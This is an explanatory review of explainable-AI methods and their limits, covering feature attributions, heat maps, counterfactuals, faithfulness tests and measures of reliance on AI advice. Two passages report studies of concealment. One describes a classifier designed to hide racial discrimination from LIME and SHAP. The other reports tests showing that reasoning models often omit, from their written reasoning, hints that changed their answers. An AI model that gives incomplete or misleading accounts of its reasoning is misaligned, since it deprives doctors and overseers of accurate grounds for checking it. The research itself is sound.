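# The Benefits of Explainable AI: Trust, Expert Involvement and the Discovery of Patterns

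## What explanation methods produce and what they are said to be good for

Explainable artificial intelligence (explainable AI or XAI) is a set of methods that show people why a machine-learning model gave an output. A machine-learning model is a program that derives its own rule from past examples and uses it to turn an input, such as a patient's record or an X-ray, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a risk. Many models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow the route from input to output by inspecting the model. Size alone can make a model a black box. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from three inputs, and even that had 941 adjustable weights. The large networks of the time had more than ten million.

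DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the US Department of Defense's research agency, describes how AI systems became harder to explain. Older systems reasoned by logical steps over symbols that people could more or less understand, so a trace of the steps could serve as an explanation. They coped badly with the real world, and the methods that replaced them worked better but were more opaque. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI back to 2004, though it caught on among researchers only after DARPA had published on its programme, which began work in May 2017.

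### Three claims made for explanations

Writers on explainable AI credit explanations with many uses, including legal compliance. Three benefits come up repeatedly: people learn when to rely on a model, experts such as doctors can check and correct what it has learned, and researchers find previously unnoticed structure in data.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, put trust first, arguing that people will not use a model they do not trust. Their example is a model that predicts flu, with an explanation that lists the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor already knows a good deal about flu and can use that knowledge to accept or reject the prediction. DARPA's call, six months later, asked for systems that users could "appropriately trust". The word "appropriately" matters because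 an explanation that simply made people more trusting would do harm whenever the model was wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues already make the claim about experts in their paper. They cite a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. A model trained on such data scores well in testing because the test data contain the same accidental correlation. Its predictions would not arouse suspicion, but someone who saw "patient ID" in a list of reasons would notice the problem. Their own example was a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist with 94% accuracy, partly by using words like "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. For medicine, Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, went further and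 called models that medical experts can interpret and verify an absolute necessity.

Samek and colleagues also argued that explanations can aid discovery, under the heading "Learning from the system". A model trained on millions of examples may pick up patterns that no person could see in a lifetime's worth of cases. They point to the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol, which astonished expert commentators and decided the game. The example is slightly odd, because nobody had an explanation of the move at the time and players could copy it just by watching. They also argue that prediction is not enough in the sciences, because physicists and biologists want to know the law behind it.

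Lundberg and Lee (2017) make all three claims at the start of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, saying that a correct interpretation of a model's output produces appropriate trust, shows how to improve the model and helps people understand the process being modeled. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) had already described much the same aims, but tied each one to how well the model performs compared with people. When the model is weaker, they wrote, explanations help researchers find its failures; when it is about as good, they help users trust it appropriately; and when it is much better, they help people learn from it.

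How well explanation methods work depends on the people using them, so DARPA planned to test them with users. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe a plan to have users do the same task with explanations, without them, with partial ones, and with an ordinary system that offers none.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Imagine a woman of 71 with high blood pressure, whose doctor wants to know her chance of a stroke in the next ten years. A model puts it at 30%. (The patient and all her numbers are invented.)

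An interpretable model is simple enough in form that its own workings explain it. One example is a medical scorecard that assigns points for each decade of age and each step in blood pressure. The doctor can add up the points by hand, and the calculation is the explanation. Other examples are short decision trees, lists of if-then rules, and generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature (a single item of input, such as age). *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts to score the risk of re-arrest. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, but by Rudin's account three rules about age and past crimes do equally well.

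If the model is a black box, the doctor needs a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after the model has been trained. This often means building a second, simpler model that imitates the black box.

Researchers disagree about whether black boxes are necessary. In its call, DARPA assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability and illustrated it with a graph. Rudin pointed out that the graph had no data behind it, and Gunning and Aha label their own version notional. As counter-evidence, she cites work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The large gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data and trying again, which an interpretable model makes easier. This evidence is persuasive for tables of meaningful measurements, like the patient's record. For images,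 Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains and claims only that some forms of interpretability can be built into such networks without loss of accuracy.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. The scorecard explains the model's behaviour for every patient, while most post-hoc methods explain one output, here the 30% for this woman. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes this as a retreat from an older standard, under which a model counted as interpretable only if someone could briefly summarise its whole behaviour. An explanation of the whole model can differ from an explanation of one output, since kidney function might strongly affect the model's output for most patients but barely affect hers. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to put it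 into use. To help people decide whether to trust a model, they propose showing them a handful of explained cases, which an algorithm selects to cover the most important features between them.

### Feature attribution

A feature attribution is a score for how much a feature contributed to one output of a model. An attribution method takes the trained model and one case, and gives each feature a score that is positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down.

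LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, gets its numbers by experimenting on the model. It first describes the case in parts that a person can understand and that can be present or absent, such as words in a text, patches in an image, or, for the patient, "high blood pressure" and "no diabetes". It then makes thousands of copies of the case with some parts switched off at random and runs the model on each. Copies closer to the original count more in the next step, which explains the model's output using the weights from a simple weighted sum of a few parts, fitted to match the model's outputs on the copies as closely as possible.

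The procedure doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it works on any model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation holds, at best, only for inputs close to the case being explained, and that if the model is highly non-linear even there, no weighted sum will fit it. The explanation also can't express anything beyond the parts into which the input is divided. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, for example, no selection of image patches will show that.

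SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee, shares out the output by a rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. The score of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features without *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are available. The square bracket is the change in the output when *i* joins the group. The fraction is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the group *S* comes before *i*. So the score is the average change that a feature makes, over every order in which the features could come in.

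Suppose the model predicting the patient's risk uses only age and blood pressure. The predicted risk is 10% with neither feature, which is the average over everybody. It is 20% with her age alone, 14% with her blood pressure alone, and 30% with both. The two features can be added in two orders, and each order has a weight of one half.

| Order | Age adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then blood pressure | 20 − 10 = 10 points | 30 − 20 = 10 points |
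| Blood pressure, then age | 30 − 14 = 16 points | 14 − 10 = 4 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 13 points | 7 points |

The rule assigns 13 points of the 20-point rise from 10% to 30% to age and 7 to blood pressure. Alone, age would have added 10 points and blood pressure 4. The other 6 points come from the combination, and the rule splits them evenly. A doctor who sees only "blood pressure: 7" therefore cannot tell that in this model high blood pressure matters more at the patient's age.

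Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of scores meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the output; an absent feature must score zero; and if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall. The proof settles how to divide the output once somebody has decided what "not available" means, but that decision affects the scores. SHAP takes an average, so the 20% for age alone is the average over people of her age, many of whom also have high blood pressure. It is not what the model would return for a healthy 71-year-old. In practice, programs often simplify further by treating the features as independent, which here means pairing her age with blood pressures from the whole data set, including those of young people. They also have to sample, because the number of groups doubles with every feature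 and reaches about a million with twenty features.

### Heat maps

The patient also has a chest X-ray, which a neural network classifies as showing heart failure. The features of an image are its pixels, and a list of pixel scores is hard to interpret, so programs draw the scores as colours over the image to make a heat map.

Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, takes an image, a network and a class chosen by the user, such as a chest X-ray and "heart failure". A typical image network turns the picture into a stack of small grids, each recording where a visual pattern appears and how strongly. Grad-CAM measures how much the score for "heart failure" would change if the values in each grid of the last such layer changed slightly, and averages the results into one weight per grid. It then adds the weighted grids together into a map and sets negative values to zero, so that only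 evidence for the class remains. For the networks in the paper, the map was 14 by 14 cells, stretched to fit the image. On the X-ray, it might show a warm-coloured blur over the heart.

The meaning of the colour depends on the method. Samek and colleagues compare two methods on a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. Sensitivity analysis marks the pixels where a change would alter the score most. It highlights the flowers because removing them would reveal more of the rooster. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which redistributes the final score backwards through the network, marks the comb and wattle that the network used. A reader who mistook the sensitivity map for a map of the evidence would wrongly conclude that the network identifies roosters by flowers.

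Rudin objects more generally that a heat map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. She shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one of the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one of the evidence that it is a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. Similarly, a map that highlights a patient's heart would be consistent with a network that had detected the heart's size, its outline or a pacemaker.

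### Similar cases, counterfactuals, concepts and text

Another way to explain the X-ray result is to show the doctor other X-rays. A program can find the training images that the network represents most like the patient's X-ray and show them beside it with their diagnoses. Some models instead store a set of typical cases or image parts, called prototypes, and classify a new image by its resemblance to them. *This Looks Like That* (2018) describes such a model for image recognition, and its title summarizes the explanation a user gets. The doctor still has to work out how the images are alike.

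Counterfactual explanations may suit the patient better than her doctor. They describe a changed version of the input that would have led to a different output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000, who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. A patient might be told, "If your systolic blood pressure had been 130 instead of 165, your risk score would have been 16%." To find such a statement, a program searches for the altered record closest to the real one for which the model gives the desired output. Wachter and colleagues measure closeness by adding up the changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies, which favours answers that change only one or two features. When they tried this on a network for diabetes risk, they found, for instance, that one woman's score would have been 0.51 if her insulin reading two hours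 into the test had been 154.3.

The search does not by itself rule out impossible values. On the law school data, it at first proposed values like 0.3 for race, which the data record only as 0 or 1. The method also assumes no causal model, so the patient's counterfactual describes only what the program would return for a different record. Lowering her blood pressure with a drug may not produce that result. A counterfactual also need not include every relevant factor, so her age may have mattered even though hers mentions only blood pressure.

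Doctors tend to think in terms like "enlarged heart" rather than in pixels or patches. A property like this, which people can name and a model may represent or use, is called a concept. To get a concept-based explanation, someone supplies a concept, usually through example images with and without it, and the method estimates whether the network represents the concept and how much the output depends on it. Gunning and Aha report that one DARPA team probed networks for user-defined concepts, then systematically added or removed them to measure the effect. Concept bottleneck models are designed to predict named concepts first and then predict the diagnosis from those concepts.

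Lastly, a language model can write an explanation in words, such as "The heart is enlarged and there is fluid at the base of both lungs, which suggests heart failure." This kind of explanation is the easiest to read, and readers need no training to understand it, but it is also the most loosely tied to the computation it explains. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses systems in which a separate text generator learns from explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to produce what a person would say, and this training does not guarantee that its explanations match what the classifier did.

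### Faithful and plausible

People often confuse faithful explanations with plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes plausibility, defined this way, as independent of whether the model was right, and regards pursuing it as an ethical problem.

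Suppose the network classified the patient's X-ray by a mark in the corner that only the cardiac ward's portable machine prints. The explanation citing her enlarged heart would then be plausible but unfaithful. A heat map that highlighted the corner would seem implausible, but it would be faithful and far more useful.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin again uses the example of predicting re-arrest. Most models for this use age and criminal history but not race, which correlates with both in the data. A simple imitation of such a model could therefore predict its outputs well with the rule "this person is black", but it would be wrong to conclude that the model itself uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, whose formula is secret.

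Because an explanation simplifies the model, it will nearly always be unfaithful somewhere, so Jacovi and Goldberg ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of giving a yes or no. They also argue that human judgment can't measure it, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation. Researchers are left with indirect tests, such as deleting the supposedly important features to see whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem, with results that vary across tasks and models.

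### What each benefit requires

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Its benefit comes from appropriate reliance, which means following the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Explanations support this if they look different for right and wrong outputs, and they don't strictly have to be faithful to do so. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights, even though every one misdescribes the model. Conversely, a perfectly faithful explanation may not help. If the stroke model gives "age and blood pressure" as its reasons for every elderly patient, the doctor sees the same reasons whether the risk estimate is right or badly off. Users also bring their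 own ideas to an explanation. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), Druce, Niehaus and colleagues look back on their part in the DARPA programme and report that people formed "fantastically wrong" pictures of how the AI worked and were often hard to talk out of them.

Expert checking needs faithful explanations. The doctor compares the model's reasons with medical knowledge, and this comparison is worthless if the reasons shown are not the ones the model used. The doctor may then approve a network that relies on a mark in the corner of the image, or send a sound one back for repair. The explanation must also be specific enough for the doctor to disagree with, and a blurry highlight over the heart may not be.

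Discovery requires a faithful explanation and a pattern that also holds in the world, and no explanation can show that it does. Rudin notes that "explanation" in this field means an account of how a model works, not how the world works. Suppose feature attributions for thousands of patients give a high score to a blood marker that no one had connected with stroke. If the attributions are faithful, researchers know that the model uses the marker, but not why the marker predicts stroke in these data. Doctors may order the test mainly for patients they are already worried about, in which case the marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the disease. AlphaGo's strange move was tested during the game itself, but testing the blood marker would require new patients, preferably from hospitals that order the test for other reasons, and then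 an experiment to find out whether changing the marker affects the risk of stroke.

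## Whether an explanation is true of the model

Expert checking and discovery both depend on faithful explanations, but nobody has the true explanation of a black box to compare them with. One test is to delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's output changes. However, the output may change simply because the altered input, such as an X-ray with a grey square over the heart, is unlike anything in the training data. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a refinement called Remove and Retrain, in which researchers retrain the model with and without the supposedly important features. The paper adds that people often have no access to the model they want explained. Even with access, they would be testing a retrained model that differs from the original.

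### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a more modest test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (saliency maps are another name for heat maps). They reasoned that if a heat map describes what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning.

They took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and computed heat maps for several pictures, including one of a junco, a small bird. Then they replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers and computed the maps again. They worked down through the network this way in 17 stages, until every trained weight had been replaced. At each stage they compared the new maps with the originals by eye and with four measures of similarity.

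| Method | How it scores a pixel | After scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the class score would change if the pixel changed slightly | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted grids from the last image layer | Map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values dropped on the way back through the network | Map stayed the same |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Map stayed the same |
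| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Looked similar, but the signs were scrambled |
| Integrated Gradients | The pixel's difference from a blank image, multiplied by the average gradient on the way from blank to real | Looked similar, but the signs were scrambled |

With the last two methods, the outline of the bird was still visible after several stages of scrambling, although the pattern of pixels counting for and against "junco" lost all relation to the original almost immediately. Both methods multiply a quantity derived from the network by the image itself, so the image's outline remains in the result. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture and involves no trained model. Its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

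In their other test, they shuffled the labels on a set of handwritten digits and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network did no better than chance on new digits, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a zero, as if they were good evidence.

A method that fails these tests is useless for finding out what a network has learned. Passing is much weaker evidence that a method is useful, since a program that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass. Grad-CAM passed, but on one of the four measures, which compares the structure of two images, its maps stayed about as similar as those of the methods that failed.

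*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test results depend on the pictures used. If a picture contains a single object, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. The paper therefore used pictures containing two things, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these pictures, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object and passed the test. The 2018 failures therefore show that a convincing map of a single object is poor evidence that guided backpropagation reflects what the network has learned, but not that it never does. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new type of image network.

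### Methods that disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attributions at work. Of them, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They meant that the methods gave different top features, ranked the features in a different order or gave the same feature opposite signs. One data scientist described a refused loan where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal in one explanation and weighed against refusal in another.

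The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets. On a network trained on COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave partly reversed rankings for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on text, where for most pairs fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in a news item had the same rank in both explanations. On images, agreement varied between pairs. LIME and SHAP, which both scored large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, both scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

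Finally, they showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen people who work on or with machine learning and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Suppose the stroke model's predicted risk rises with blood pressure up to 160 and then levels off. The patient's reading is 165, so the gradient is zero, because a small change in her blood pressure would not change the prediction. SHAP gives her blood pressure a positive score, because the model predicts a higher risk for her than it would with an average reading. A doctor who sees a bar labelled "importance" cannot tell which of these it shows.

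*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more. This would spare people from choosing between conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. For example, guided backpropagation produces images similar to those of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all.

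Rankings can also change when the method stays the same. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure tend to rise together, so a model can use either one and predict about equally well. If a hospital trains the model twice, a faithful ranking may put systolic pressure first for one version and diastolic pressure first for the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no method can rank all the features in such data both faithfully and stably, and a proof-checking program has verified the core proof. A researcher who finds an unfamiliar blood marker at the top of a ranking would be wise to retrain the model a few times before drawing conclusions from it.

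### What a score leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a broader result about methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between this output and an average output:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here φ*ⱼ* is the score of feature *j*, *f*(*x*) is the output for this patient, and the last term is the average output over a comparison group. A method is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, it gives each feature the score it would get from its curve alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

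Suppose a model uses only blood pressure and returns 30% for the patient and 10% on average. Her blood pressure must then score 20 points. In one version of this model, the risk rises from 29% at a pressure of 160 to 31% at 170. In another, it falls from 31% to 29% over the same range. Both return 30% at her pressure of 165, and it is easy to draw the rest of each curve so that the average stays at 10%. Her blood pressure therefore scores 20 points in both versions, even though a slightly lower reading would reduce the first version's output and increase the second's.

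The theorem says that such pairs always exist, given two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the patient's value, with some of the comparison group outside the range in question. The type of model must also be flexible enough to take any shape outside that range, as neural networks of ordinary size are. Suppose a doctor has some rule for deciding from the scores whether the output rises or falls with blood pressure near 165. Call the rule's worst-case chance of being right about a rising model its specificity, and its worst-case chance of being right about a falling one its sensitivity. Then

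$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. The same is true of deciding whether the output responds to the feature at all. The theorem does not apply to linear models, where these methods work, or to people who know more about the model than its scores.

The result also covers only the worst case, and real networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of small images. To get the true answers, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and watched the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing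 on images. The image test was harsh because it treated single pixels as features, and nobody reads a heat map one pixel at a time. The results for tables are harder to dismiss, since people use SHAP most confidently on tables. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

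They recommend testing the model directly. A doctor who wants to know what happens at a blood pressure of 155 can enter 155. In a harder case, they ask whether a 5% change to ten pixels where a watermark appears on an X-ray would change the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs of the model would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This method tests only the effects somebody thinks to check, so it does little to reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects.

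People can also design a model so that its importance scores hide what it does. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that judged real defendants by race alone, yet neither method listed race as important for any of the defendants tested. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. Until there is good evidence that such defences work, a regulator should not accept LIME or SHAP explanations as proof that a company's model is fair.

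### Reasoning written by language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like a ready-made explanation of the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual way to test it, which is to plant a hint. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record the answer. They then ask again with an added sentence, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is an option the model did not choose. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

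*Lie to Me* (2026) ran this kind of test on recent reasoning models, with another language model judging whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. When a hint had changed the answer, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

The type of hint mattered as much as the model. When the hint pressed the model to be consistent, the reasoning acknowledged it only 34% of the time on average. The averages were 74% and 73% for the hints that the paper labels "grader" and "unethical", perhaps because these hints were explicit and hard to explain away. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, acknowledged 96% of the grader hints but only 24% of those that invited it to agree with somebody's opinion. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model which reports one kind of influence will report another.

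*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The hint might lead the model to give more weight to some fact, and the written steps might then correctly describe how it got from that fact to the answer. A model may also mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint played no part in reaching it. The paper's experiments used fairly small models, with three to eight billion weights, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to the models in *Lie to Me*. The objection is fair about the word "faithful", because an incomplete account need not be false, but such an account can still mislead a doctor. If a note in the patient's file saying "probably heart failure" tipped the model towards that diagnosis, the doctor most needs to know about the note, and could easily miss that it was left out of fluent reasoning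 about fluid in the lungs.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes will fail. If an explanation matched the black box completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader doesn't know which. Anyone looking for faults also has two models to troubleshoot. She concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use a model that needs no separate explanation.

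This argument works best against explanations that imitate the whole model. A counterfactual such as "at a blood pressure of 130, your score would have been 16%" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it can be exactly true. Rudin replies that a true but partial explanation may still not help people combine the score with what else they know. She reports that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but many may not know that it is left out. On a scorecard, they would see that it was missing.

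Rudin also worries about typing errors. If clerks get 1% of the entries on the long COMPAS form wrong, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. But COMPAS is an odd example of a black box. Rudin says its formula is secret rather than complicated, and that it would count as interpretable if the company published it.

Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would oblige organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She admits that interpretable models take more computing and expertise to build, but says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box.

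Her critics reply that such problems exist, above all in imaging. Borra, Dey and colleagues write in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) that transparent models such as decision trees often lack the capacity to handle medical images. Babic and colleagues, whose 2021 article Health Exec summarises in *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, share Rudin's low view of post-hoc explanations and say they give people "ersatz understanding", but they regard the black box as typically the most accurate option. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tabular data, so for scans someone has to compare transparent and black-box models task by task. Her weaker proposal would produce those comparisons.

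### Validation in place of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share the doubts about post-hoc explanations, but for medicine they recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead, because explanations can fail in ways that mislead a doctor about an individual patient. Internal validation tests the model on patients held back from the original data, and external validation on patients from elsewhere. Ghassemi and colleagues also warn against requiring models used in clinics to be explainable. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) reports a similar argument, that clinicians care more about having reliable information from a trustworthy source than about knowing exactly how the source arrived at it.

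External validation can show that a model is faulty without explaining it. Borra and colleagues describe a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres, in which models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one scanning protocol did worse on images from another. Their AUC fell by 0.05 on average, a loss that a heat map would not have measured. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

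*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) concedes many of the criticisms but calls explainable AI the main tool for preventing a loss of control over these systems, which it says validation alone cannot do. The argument has some merit, because validation covers only the hospitals and years tested and will miss a shortcut that works in all of them. If accuracy drops after a hospital buys new scanners, even an imperfect explanation may suggest where to look for the cause. A hospital can demand validation and also use explanations, provided that it treats the explanations as leads to check. Validation is the better guide to whether the hospital should use the stroke model. It is less helpful in deciding about the 71-year-old, because knowing that the model is right for nine patients in ten does not tell the doctor whether it is right for this one.

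## How an explanation could help a person rely on AI correctly

An explanation would be most useful to the doctor if it helped identify the patients the model is wrong about. That is different from making the doctor trust the model more.

### Why more trust is not the goal

Reliance, unlike trust, is a behaviour, and people can have either without the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that one person may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, while another may have to rely on a system they do not trust. Trust questionnaires therefore predict behaviour only loosely. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's advice more often, but the scores accounted for only 18% of the variation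 in how often people followed it.

An explanation can also raise trust without containing any information. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on a recommender system in which empty explanations increased trust nearly as much as real ones. Doctors who responded the same way might follow wrong advice more often, which researchers call overreliance.

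Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. In their definition, a person trusts a model if they believe it will keep to a "contract", such as giving correct diagnoses or treating racial groups equally, and accept the risk that it won't. The trust is warranted if the model's ability to keep the contract causes it. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who believes a model's predictions because it has a polished interface. This user may often be right, because well-funded developers may produce both good interfaces and good models. But the user would still trust the model if somebody ruined it without changing the interface.

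Researchers can therefore test how much of people's trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model worse or replacing it with one that is always right, and seeing how much the trust changes. If doctors found a model's explanations just as reassuring after researchers had ruined the model, the explanations would be increasing trust regardless of the model's accuracy, as a polished interface can.

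On this view, explanations should also lead people to distrust a model when distrust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time on a two-way choice, no better than chance. An explanation then shows that the model is more likely to be right for some groups of people than for others. The model is no more accurate, but its users now have some idea when to rely on it. How much an explanation helps depends on what users already know. A small decision tree is easy to follow, but it gives laypeople no grounds for trusting a diagnosis if they don't know what good diagnostic reasoning looks like.

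### Measuring reliance

Most experimenters measure reliance by asking a person for an answer, showing them the model's advice and letting them answer again. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight cases.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What the person did |
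|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Corrected an error by following the advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Kept an error despite good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept a right answer despite bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave up a right answer for bad advice |
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a right answer that the advice supported |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Gave up a right answer that the advice supported |
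| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Stayed wrong, with no good advice to follow |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Corrected an error without help from the advice |

An older way of scoring ignores the first answer. It counts every right final answer as appropriate reliance, even if the person would have given it without the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use only the top four rows of the table, where either the person or the model was right at the start but not both. They define two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates as fractions:

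$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{right first answers kept after wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

Both equal 1 for a person who always sides with whichever of the two is right.

In another invented example, a doctor judges 100 X-rays, gets 60 right, and then sees advice from a model that is right on 80. On 32 X-rays the doctor was wrong and the model right, and the doctor corrects 24 of them, for an RAIR of 0.75. On 12 the doctor was right and the model wrong, and the doctor keeps the right answer on 6, for an RSR of 0.5. Both were right on 48. If the doctor changes nothing where the two agreed, the final score is 48 + 24 + 6 = 78. A doctor who copied the model every time would have an RAIR of 1, an RSR of 0 and a score of 80.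 Judged by accuracy alone, copying looks like the better use of the model, even though a doctor who copies catches none of its mistakes.

Anything that makes people more compliant tends to raise RAIR and lower RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar pattern with explanations that include examples. People who saw them had a higher RAIR than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than people who saw no examples.

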